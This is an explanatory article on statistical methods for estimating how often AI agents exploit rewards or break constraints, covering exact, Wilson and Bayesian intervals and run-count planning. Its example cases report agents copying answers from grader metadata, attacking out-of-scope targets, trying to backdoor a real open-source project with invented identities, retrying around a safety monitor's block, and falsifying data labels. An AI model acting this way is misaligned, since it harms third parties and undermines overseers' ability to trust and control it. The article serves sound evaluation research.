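# Estimating how often AI agents exploit rewards or break constraints when violations are rare and runs are expensive

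## What a violation rate is and why agent runs make it hard to measure

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to run commands, edit files or browse the internet. Occasionally an agent earns a good score by cheating, or does something its operators had ruled out. The violation rate is the probability that this happens in a single attempt at a task. AI developers and government testing bodies want to know this rate before a model is released or left to work unsupervised, and they usually estimate it by running the agent many times and counting the violations. This works well enough when the rate is one in five, but when it is one in ten thousand, the count is usually zero, because each attempt costs dollars and takes anything from minutes to more than a day, which limits how many they can run.

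### Runs, exploits and broken constraints

A run, also called a rollout, is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from the first prompt until the agent stops. The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies tools, memory and prompts, and a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Two runs with the same model, scaffold and task usually differ because a language model draws each piece of its output at random from a set of likely continuations. The seed is the source of that randomness. An agent may open a certain file in one run but not in the next, so a violation can occur once and not recur even when the setup is unchanged.

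An exploit is an action that earns reward or a passing score without doing the intended task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes one by o3, an OpenAI model. The agent had to search a 50-megabyte service log and write out the identifiers of entries that met certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. Instead, it listed its task directory, found a metadata file meant for the grading software, and copied the answers in two calls. The identifiers were right, so the grader marked the run correct. Only a separate monitor, which flags any read of that metadata, detected the exploit.

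A constraint violation is an action that breaks a rule or limit the agent was given. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated hacking exercise and told it that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model still occasionally carried out complete supply-chain attacks on simulated internet targets, inserting malicious code into software that others rely on.

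### A probability over a stated population

Give each run a label V, equal to 1 if the run contains at least one exploit or constraint violation and 0 if it contains none. The violation rate p is the probability that V = 1 for a run drawn from a stated population: a mix of tasks, a scaffold, the seeds, and a budget of time or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). If task t makes up a share w(t) of the population, and p(t) is the probability of a violation on that task across seeds, then

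p = Σ w(t) · p(t)

with the scaffold and budget held fixed. Take two tasks, one on which the agent never cheats and one on which it cheats 4% of the time. An even mix gives p = 2%. A mix of nine to one in favour of the harmless task gives 0.4%, with the same agent behaving in the same way.

Real differences between populations are at least as large. Thaman measured exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, then gave the models harder variants of the same tasks. The shortcuts were the same, but the honest solutions were longer. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be chance at these sample sizes, but no model's rate fell, which is hard to attribute to chance. When Thaman instead changed the environment by blocking access to files such as the metadata above, tightening the output checks and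 verifying each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%).

A model's violation rate also depends on its instructions, so no single rate is the "true" one. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs in AISI's simulated exercise, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, before AISI rewrote the exercise's scope rules. With the rewritten rules, Astra's attacks became occasional.

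The scaffold's effect is harder to assess from this evidence because Thaman used only one scaffold, a plain loop with a shell, a Python interpreter and file access, no retries, and a limit of 15 minutes per task. Thaman cautions that other tools, prompts or retry rules may change the results. The meaning of "one run" also needs stating, because one observation is a single step in part of the benchmark and a whole chain of up to seven dependent steps in another. Percentages per step and per chain are not directly comparable, since a longer chain gives the agent more chances to cheat.

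### Nineteen actions in ten of 122 runs

Published figures often conflate quantities that sound alike. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, is a good case to work through. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure the most that models could do, it ran seven of them, for 122 runs in total, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers (filters against misuse) switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the evaluation and checked all the runs using automated transcript scans and manual review.

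The review found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this effort lasted 34 hours. Hardly any of it could have happened under a 15-minute limit.

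The runs divide between the models as follows. The counts come from AISI, and the percentages and the last model row are calculated from them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share of runs | Violating actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Four quantities are in play here:

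- The share of runs with at least one violation is 10 in 122, or 8.2%. This is the direct estimate of p.
- The number of violating actions per run is 19 in 122, about 0.16. It depends on how an analyst cuts up a long episode. The Mythos 5 agent replaced its malicious code twice after people caught it, and someone has to decide whether that makes one action or three.
- The share of tasks on which a violation ever occurs can only be a half or one, since there were two ranges and at least one of them saw a violation. This figure also climbs with the number of runs per task. If every task in a benchmark had a violation rate of 2%, five runs on each would catch a violation on about 10% of the tasks, and fifty runs on each would catch one on about 64%.
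- The expected number of violations in deployment is the number of deployed runs multiplied by the rate in the deployment population.

The 122 runs cannot be used to estimate the violation rate in deployment. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs had no filters, but the public gets these models with filters on. Willison (2026) wrote on his weblog that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters, in effect attributing much of the rate to the setup.

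The 8.2% figure needs care even as an estimate of p for this evaluation, because it depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model. If each of the seven models had received an equal share of the runs, with the same rates as in the table, the pooled figure would have been 3.4%. The breakdown by model is more useful, but it doesn't settle which model is worse. AISI does not offer it as a comparison, and The Hacker News points out that nothing in the report establishes that the two models faced matching conditions. In the same article, The Hacker News calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate". Dividing each count by that model's number of runs gives a rate, but doesn't resolve the doubt about conditions.

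The ten violating runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. Conditions also differed between runs, because in a number of them a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. That probably raised the violation rate, although AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

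The rate also depends on what counts as a violation. AISI acknowledges that nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid social engineering, so counting only breaches of written rules would give a lower number, perhaps a much lower one. AISI seems to take a broader view. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) treats the incident as an alignment failure, and its definition of alignment includes respecting the limits a model has been given. It seems right to call these actions violations, since no reasonable operator would have thought they were permitted, but evaluators have to decide this before they count. They also have to decide whether to include attempts. The 29.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra refers to completed attacks, and by that standard the 34-hour campaign would not count because the maintainer never merged the code.

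The 21% in the table covers whole runs from the first prompt. A later figure from the same incident, 83%, is the probability of an attack given that a run has already reached one particular state, which most runs may never reach. Anthropic replayed the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack many times from that point, and the model started the attack in 83% of the replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's notes to warn it that real people could come to harm.

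More runs under the present rules would not make the July estimate more precise either. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of how AISI designs its tests. Because of these changes, any new runs come from a different population.

### From a small rate to a number of events

A rate of 8% is easy to take seriously. The harder cases are rates such as 0.01%, one run in ten thousand, which sound negligible and may not be. If runs are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the probability that N runs are all clean is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one violation is

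1 − (1 − p)^N

while the expected number of violations is N · p. At p = 0.01%, a test of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of containing a violation. For 10,000 runs the chance is 63%. A million runs make a violation practically certain, and the expected number is 100. A popular coding agent could plausibly get through a million runs quickly, so an evaluator may see a perfectly clean test of a model that goes on to break rules a hundred times.

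The formula for the chance of at least one violation assumes that runs are independent, but the formula for the expected number does not. Suppose runs come in batches of a thousand with a shared setup, and one setup in ten thousand has a fault that makes every run in its batch produce a violation. The rate per run is still 0.01%, and a million runs still produce 100 violations on average. But because the violations come in groups of a thousand, the chance of seeing any in a million runs is only about 10%.

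Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, or 0.002%, but three outside organisations were affected. In a later review, Anthropic put the total at four and found no others of similar or worse severity. It traced all four to evaluations from one partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet while its instructions described a simulation without access. The 0.002% therefore averages over many runs in which such an incident could hardly have happened. The rate among the misconfigured runs may have been far higher, and that rate is more useful for predicting the next incident.

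### Why clean runs carry so little information

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the violation rate p is 1% or 0.01%. A run with a violation is 100 times as probable under the higher rate, so a single one is strong evidence for it. A clean run has probability 99% under the higher rate and 99.99% under the lower, so it favors the lower rate by a factor of only 1.01. It takes about 460 clean runs to offset the evidence from one violation. Nearly all the information about p comes from violations, and when p is small there are few or none. A hundred clean runs in a row have probability 99% if p is 0.01% and 90% if p is 0.1%, so this result barely helps distinguish those two rates.

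With k violations in n independent runs, the natural estimate of the violation rate p is k/n. Its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For small p, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(np). The relative precision therefore depends on the expected number of violations, np, and more runs improve it only by raising that number.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had this problem with a task far simpler than an agent run. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to complete one line of code that compares two secret tokens safely, and wanted to know whether the training had made unsafe completions rarer. Two thousand samples from each model, before and after training, typically contained no failures, so they could not tell which model was safer. Telling them apart took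 a few hundred thousand samples in total. They also point to published evaluations that rely on finding zero failures, including one that reported no instance of one kind of misbehaviour by OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 samples.

An evaluator can afford a few hundred thousand samples when each is a line of code that a parser can check, but agent runs cost much more. Thaman paid between $5 and $50 per run for tasks of at most 15 minutes. At a violation rate of 0.01%, an evaluator would need 10,000 such runs to expect a single violation. Those runs would cost $50,000 to $500,000, and there would still be a 37% chance that none of them contained a violation.

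## Confidence intervals when few or no violations are seen

A set of runs with no violations rules out high violation rates but not low ones, and a confidence interval gives an upper bound on the rate. The several formulas for this interval nearly agree once an evaluator has counted thirty violations. With no violations, the highest of the usual upper bounds is more than one and a half times the lowest, and the textbook formula, the normal approximation, gives an interval of zero width.

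### The binomial model and the textbook interval

Suppose an evaluator makes n runs, each with the same probability p of a violation, and no run affects another. The number of violations X then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to pick x runs out of n. All the intervals below assume this model, and they come out too narrow if runs are correlated, as Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, cautions about repeated answers to the same prompt.

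A 95% confidence interval is a rule that turns the count x into a range of rates. If evaluators repeated the same evaluation many times, the interval's coverage would be the share of repetitions in which the range contained the true p. Bai and Lam (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, call an interval valid if its coverage is at least the stated level for every value of p. Safety claims should meet this standard because nobody knows p beforehand.

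The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, takes the estimate p̂ = x/n and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. When x = 0, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 regardless of the number of runs. This happens because the formula estimates random error from the spread in the data, and data without a violation have no spread. With one, two or three violations, the interval has some width, but its lower limit is negative.

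If the expected number of violations np is 1, an evaluation has a 37% chance of containing none. When it contains none, the textbook interval always misses the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed 63%.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found that this interval's coverage is erratic far more often than statisticians had realised, and concluded that the usual textbook conditions for using it "cannot be trusted". One such condition is to use the interval only after seeing about 30 violations, and Bai and Lam explain why this is hard to justify in theory. The normal approximation is good when np, the expected number of violations, is large. An evaluator who has counted 30 violations infers that np is near 30, but that inference already relies on a similar approximation.

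### The exact interval and the rule of three

Clopper and Pearson's method from 1934, usually called the exact interval, uses the binomial probabilities directly. It goes through the candidate values of p and discards those under which the observed count would be too surprising. Write α for one minus the confidence level, so α = 0.05 at 95%. The two limits solve

P(X ≤ x, if p is the upper limit) = α/2

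P(X ≥ x, if p is the lower limit) = α/2

and the lower limit is 0 when x = 0. Statistical software finds both limits as percentiles of a beta distribution.

With no violations the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. If the evaluator wants only an upper bound, all of α goes into that one limit. Setting (1 − p)^n = α and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

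For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule is slightly conservative. With 100 clean runs it gives 3%, compared with an exact bound of 2.95%, and with 10 clean runs it gives 30%, compared with 25.9%.

For example, the o4-mini result mentioned earlier was zero violations in 2,800 runs. It comes from a 2025 study of training meant to stop models from scheming, by Schoen and colleagues from the testing organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, the model was a version of o4-mini with that training, and it never misgraded in those runs. The exact 95% upper bound on its misgrading rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/2800), or 0.107%, about one run in 935. The rule of three gives the same percentage to three decimal places.

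If the true violation rate were above 0.107%, an evaluation of 2,800 runs would have had less than a 5% chance of showing no violations. This bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.107%, because calculating that probability requires a prior. Zero observed violations are also compatible with far lower rates, such as one in a million.

A single violation raises the upper bound considerably. With one, two or three violations in n runs, the exact one-sided 95% bounds are about 4.7/n, 6.3/n and 7.8/n. One case of misgrading in the 2,800 runs would have raised the bound from 0.107% to 0.169%.

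### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided 95% upper bound allows the whole 5% at the top and sets no lower limit. With zero violations the lower limit is 0 in any case, so the two-sided interval gains nothing from the 2.5% reserved for the lower end. Its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), about 3.7/n, compared with about 3.0/n for the one-sided bound. For the 2,800 runs, the two-sided upper limit is 0.132% and the one-sided bound is 0.107%.

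A one-sided 95% upper bound and a two-sided 95% interval are both correct, and published reports use both, so a reader comparing two models has to check which one each report gives. An evaluator should choose between them before seeing the count. Planning a two-sided interval but switching to the one-sided bound whenever the count is zero reduces coverage to slightly below 95% for some rates. A one-sided bound suits the question of whether a model is safe enough to release. A two-sided interval is better for describing a rate or comparing two models, because a high lower limit is also informative for those purposes.

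### The Wilson interval

Wilson's interval keeps the normal approximation but fixes the worst fault of the textbook one. It computes the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from the estimate p̂, and keeps every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

with z = 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Solving this for p gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

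When x = 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which is about 3.84/n. The interval has a sensible width because a candidate rate above zero implies some random variation even if the data show none. In the 2,800-run example, the two-sided upper limit is 0.137%, and the one-sided limit, which uses z = 1.645, is 0.097%.

### Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

To compute a Bayesian interval, the evaluator chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over p, before the runs and then updates it with the results. The prior is usually a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with density proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1). After x violations in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and its 95th percentile is the 95% upper bound on p. The prior in effect adds a violations and b clean runs to the data.

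The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, its upper bound is 1 − α^(1/(n + 1)). This is the exact bound for n + 1 clean runs, so for 2,800 runs it is again 0.107%. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 1/2. Its bound has no simple formula, but for large n it is close to 1.92/n, or 0.069% for the same 2,800 runs.

The upper bounds of 0.107% (uniform prior) and 0.069% (Jeffreys prior) differ only because of the prior, since both calculations use the same likelihood, (1 − p)^2800. The density of the Jeffreys prior rises steeply as p approaches zero, so it gives rates below 0.1% a prior probability of 2.0%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior. Once the runs have ruled out high rates, the shape of the prior near zero determines how the remaining probability is spread. In terms of pseudo-counts, the uniform prior adds one violation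 to the updated distribution and the Jeffreys prior adds half a violation, although none was observed. An evaluator who chose a prior with a = 0.1 could report a bound of about 0.02% from the same runs.

Neither prior reflects what anyone believes about AI agents, since both give even odds that the agent violates in more than half of its runs. Statisticians use them because the resulting intervals tend to have good coverage. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval or Wilson's for small samples, and a related interval by Agresti and Coull for larger ones. Their advice is for two-sided intervals, though, and a safety report usually needs only the upper limit. A 95% Jeffreys upper limit can be too low more than 5% of the time. If the true rate of misgrading were 0.07%, 14% of 2,800-run evaluations would have no misgraded runs, and each of those would give a "95%" bound below the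 true rate.

The table gives the limits calculated from the formulas above for the 2,800 runs, which had no violations, and for a second case with few violations. In the second case, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra still attacked out-of-scope targets in 2 of 500 runs after AISI changed the instructions in its simulated hacking exercise to rule out internet access more explicitly.

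| Method | 0 in 2,800: one-sided 95% bound | 0 in 2,800: two-sided upper limit | 2 in 500: two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% | 0% | −0.15% to 0.95% |
| Exact | 0.107% | 0.132% | 0.05% to 1.44% |
| Wilson | 0.097% | 0.137% | 0.11% to 1.45% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.107% | 0.132% | 0.12% to 1.43% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.069% | 0.090% | 0.08% to 1.28% |

With two violations, the four usable upper limits are within about 13% of each other. They get closer with more violations, because the half or whole violation that a prior adds becomes smaller relative to the number observed.

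### Priors taken from earlier models

A developer that has already tested a similar model may want to use those results. Suppose the earlier model had 5 violations in 5,000 runs and the new model had none in 2,800. Starting from a Jeffreys prior and giving all the runs full weight produces an upper bound of 0.126%. This is higher than the 0.107% bound from the new runs alone, because it includes the earlier model's five violations. If each old run counts as a tenth of a run, the bound falls to 0.091%.

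Using an old model's results as a prior for a new model is defensible when the tasks, scaffold and labelling rules are the same and the two models differ little, for example after a minor update. The evaluator should fix the weight given to the old results before seeing the new ones, and publish the bound both with and without the prior.

The available evidence suggests that violation rates often change too much between models for an estimate to borrow heavily from another model's results. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining but differ in later training. DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, so a prior built from V3's results would have pulled the estimate for R1-Zero towards a rate more than twenty times too low. Rates can also fall sharply. When OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut next to very hard hacking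 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol's record would have been a poor guide to Astra's rate, although overestimating a rate is less dangerous than underestimating it.

### Which intervals keep their stated coverage

Bai and Lam tested the intervals at a true rate of one in a million. They simulated 100,000 evaluations at each of five sample sizes, chosen so that the expected number of violations ran from 5 to 100, and counted how often each two-sided 95% interval contained the true rate. Most agent evaluations are more likely to see no violations than even their smallest case, where the expected number is 5 and the probability of a zero count is only 0.7%. The first two rows of the table below therefore cover smaller expected numbers, and are calculated directly from the formulas for a very small p. The other rows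 are Bai and Lam's.

| Expected violations (np) | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 96.6% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

(For an expected count of 5, Bai and Lam's text puts the textbook interval's coverage at 85.8%. A direct calculation agrees with the 87.0% in their table.)

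Only the exact interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Its coverage is usually above 95% because violation counts are whole numbers, so the chance of error usually cannot be set to exactly 2.5% at each end, and the method keeps it at or below that level. Wilson's interval has coverage close to 95% for most rates, but without a guarantee. Its worst case lies below the range that Bai and Lam simulated. When the expected number of violations, np, is just under 0.18, coverage drops to about 84%, because a single violation is enough to lift the lower limit above the true rate. This error overstates how often the agent commits violations. The upper limit matters more for safety, and the one-sided Wilson upper bound is only slightly too low, with coverage that can fall to about 93%.

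Bai and Lam also built two new intervals from general probability inequalities. Both are valid, but so wide that Bai and Lam advise against using them. With 2,800 clean runs, one would have an upper limit of 0.26%, twice the exact limit. However, their formulas are simple enough to analyse, so Bai and Lam could use them as a benchmark to show that the textbook and Wilson intervals have roughly the right width once there is a reasonable number of violations, even though neither is guaranteed to be valid.

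An evaluator can also keep going until a fixed number of violations has occurred, instead of fixing the number of runs. This changes the exact interval, because the number of runs is now the uncertain quantity. Suppose the first violation comes in run 2,800. The two-sided upper limit is 0.132% if the evaluator had planned to stop at the first violation, and 0.199% if the plan was 2,800 runs regardless. In simulations that stopped at the fifth violation, the exact interval covered the true rate 95.0% of the time, the Wilson interval 92.5% and the textbook interval 95.7%. The textbook interval therefore does much better than it does with a fixed number of runs. However, the evaluator can't know in advance how many runs this plan will take. At one violation per million runs, reaching the fifth would take about five million runs on average.

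Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval to anyone who needs the stated coverage guaranteed, and Wilson's otherwise. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and extra observations that come with this guarantee. When an evaluation finds no violations, the exact method needs about 11% more runs than Wilson's to reach the same one-sided 95% bound, and 56% more than the Jeffreys method. Even 56% more runs seems worthwhile for a claim that a model is safe, since the Jeffreys method needs fewer runs because it relies on a prior that wasn't chosen with AI agents in mind.

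### Published zeros and their denominators

In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had an exploit rate of 0%, the lowest of the 13 models. Thaman gives an upper limit of 1.3% for both, from the exact two-sided interval, but doesn't give the total number of observations. The design implies 275 per model, made up of 240 separately scored steps (six in each of 40 task instances) and 35 chains of steps. The exact two-sided upper limit for 0 in 275 is 1.33%, which matches the published figure, and the one-sided upper limit is 1.08%.

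The total of 275 is an inference, and it does not fit the published rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. That rate would correspond to 1.65 exploits, which is not a whole number, so the published percentages may be averages over task families instead of simple proportions. The bound also treats the six steps of an instance as independent, which they may not be.

An observed rate of zero with an upper limit of 1.3% is not clearly different from slightly higher rates. Thaman's intervals do separate DeepSeek-V3 (0.1% to 2.6%) from DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). Thaman also describes the two Claude models as cleanly separated from the next group, which includes DeepSeek-V3, but the Claude interval of 0% to 1.3% overlaps V3's. If V3 had two exploits in 275 observations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had none, two models with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about half the time.

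Both limits apply only to the standard tasks. On the harder variants, Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 1.2%. For the standard tasks, the one-sided bound of 1.08% excludes a rate that high, but the two-sided limit of 1.33% does not.

The zeros in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. One comes from a test of Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe. Each run begins just after Auto-review has blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in the setup. GPT-6 Astra never tried, which Reichherzer and colleagues cite as 0.0%. OpenAI does not state the number of runs alongside this result, so readers cannot calculate the bound.

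The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough guess. If the percentages are plain shares of runs, a nonzero share that rounds to 0.3% requires at least about 286 runs. If GPT-6 Astra had as many runs as Sol, its one-sided upper bound is about 1.0% or lower. That would show an improvement on 5%, but it would not distinguish a rate of one in a hundred from one in a million.

The same system card reports harmful outcomes in simulated office work, again without run counts. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.0% for circumventing restrictions, and its three predecessors each score 0.4%. A score of 0.4% could mean one violation in as few as 223 runs, in which case GPT-6 Astra differs from each predecessor by a single run. If the test had more than 2,000 runs, 0.0% could be rounded down from a rate that includes at least one violation.

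OpenAI reports the number of runs behind two other zero counts. Apollo Research put GPT-6 Astra in a simulated research task and looked for falsified data labels. It found them in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (exact two-sided interval 0.10% to 0.27%) and in none of 20,000 control runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Separately, OpenAI had the model redo the last turn of 54,218 past Codex tasks, and OpenAI's automated monitor flagged none of them at the highest severity level.

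| Published zero | Observations | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini after anti-scheming training: misgrading | 2,800 runs | 0.107% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5: exploits on Thaman's standard tasks | 275 each (inferred) | 1.08% |
| GPT-6 Astra: circumventing Auto-review | not stated | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra: false labels in control runs | 20,000 runs | 0.015% |
| GPT-6 Astra: highest-severity flags in Codex tasks | 54,218 final turns | 0.0055% |

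The last bound is the lowest, but it applies to final turns rather than whole runs, and it is based on flags from a monitor that may have missed violations. Apollo Research gives little weight to the low rates it found. It had only three days for testing, and at the highest reasoning setting GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. A confidence interval accounts for random variation among runs like those in the test, but not for a model behaving differently once it suspects it is being tested.

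## How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends heavily on the claim. Showing that a violation rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no violations. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within about 10% takes 100,000 runs, and showing that a new model's rate is half that takes about 47,000 runs of each model. These figures assume independent runs.

### Showing that a rate is below a limit

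To plan an evaluation, the evaluator sets the exact upper bound for clean runs equal to the limit p0 and solves for the number of runs:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p0)

With α = 0.05, this is about 3/p0. The exact numbers are 299 runs for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

With too few runs, a model that commits violations has a good chance of showing none. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, 500 runs will contain no violations 61% of the time, since 0.999^500 = 0.61. Seeing no violations in 500 runs only supports the claim that the rate is below 0.6%.

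A model that meets the limit can also fail the test. If the limit is 0.1% and the model's true rate is 0.05%, the chance of 2,995 clean runs is only 22%. The evaluator can make the test fairer by allowing a few violations, but this requires more runs, about 4.7/p0 if one violation occurs and 6.3/p0 if two do. The table shows the effect for a limit of 0.1%.

| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% |
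|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% | over 99% |

In every row, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes about 5% of the time. If the developer expects the true rate to be a tenth of the limit, allowing one or two violations is enough for an 80% chance of passing. If the rate is half the limit, the same chance takes more than six times as many runs as the zero-violation plan. The evaluator has to choose the row before the runs start.

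### Estimating the rate itself

A developer may want to know the rate itself, for instance to predict how many violations a million runs would produce. The number of runs that gives a relative standard error of ε (the standard error divided by the rate) is

n = (1 − p) / (p · ε²)

Estimating a violation rate of p = 0.1% with a relative standard error of ε = 10% takes 99,900 runs. The 95% interval is then about 20% either side of the estimate. Accepting ε = 50% reduces the number to about 4,000 runs, with four expected violations. If four occur, the exact 95% interval extends from 0.027% to 0.26%, so its upper end is more than nine times its lower end.

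Estimating a violation rate p with a relative error ε of 10% takes about 100 violations (1/ε²), whether p is 1% or 0.001%. Observing that many takes about 100/p runs, but the evaluator doesn't know p yet and has to guess it. If the guess is ten times too high, the planned runs will contain about 10 violations instead of 100, and the relative error will be about 32%.

### Showing that one model violates less than another

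Suppose models A and B have true rates pA and pB, and the evaluator runs each n times. The difference between the two observed rates has standard error

SE = √([pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / n)

At the usual 5% level, the evaluator declares a difference if the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The power of the comparison is the chance of declaring a difference that really exists. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. Setting pA − pB = (1.96 + 0.84) · SE and solving for n gives

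n = 7.85 · [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

runs per model. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs of each. A one-sided test, which only asks whether B is better, replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about 3,700. For small rates, detecting a halving takes about 47/pA runs per model, or 470,000 if the higher rate is 0.01%.

Large differences are much easier to detect than small ones, and AISI's published rates include both. The Decoder reports these rates of unprompted cheating in AISI's cyber evaluations: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eight models attacked uninvolved third parties in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The rates included 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.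 The table applies the formula to the published rates, treating them as the true ones.

| Comparison | Rates | Runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated attacks | 29.2% and 6.3% | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, cheating | 14.1% and 7.8% | 380 |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, simulated attacks | 1% and 0.3% | 2,100 |
| Hypothetical halving | 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
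| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating | 14.1% and 12.6% | 8,100 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated attacks | 8% and 7% | 11,000 |

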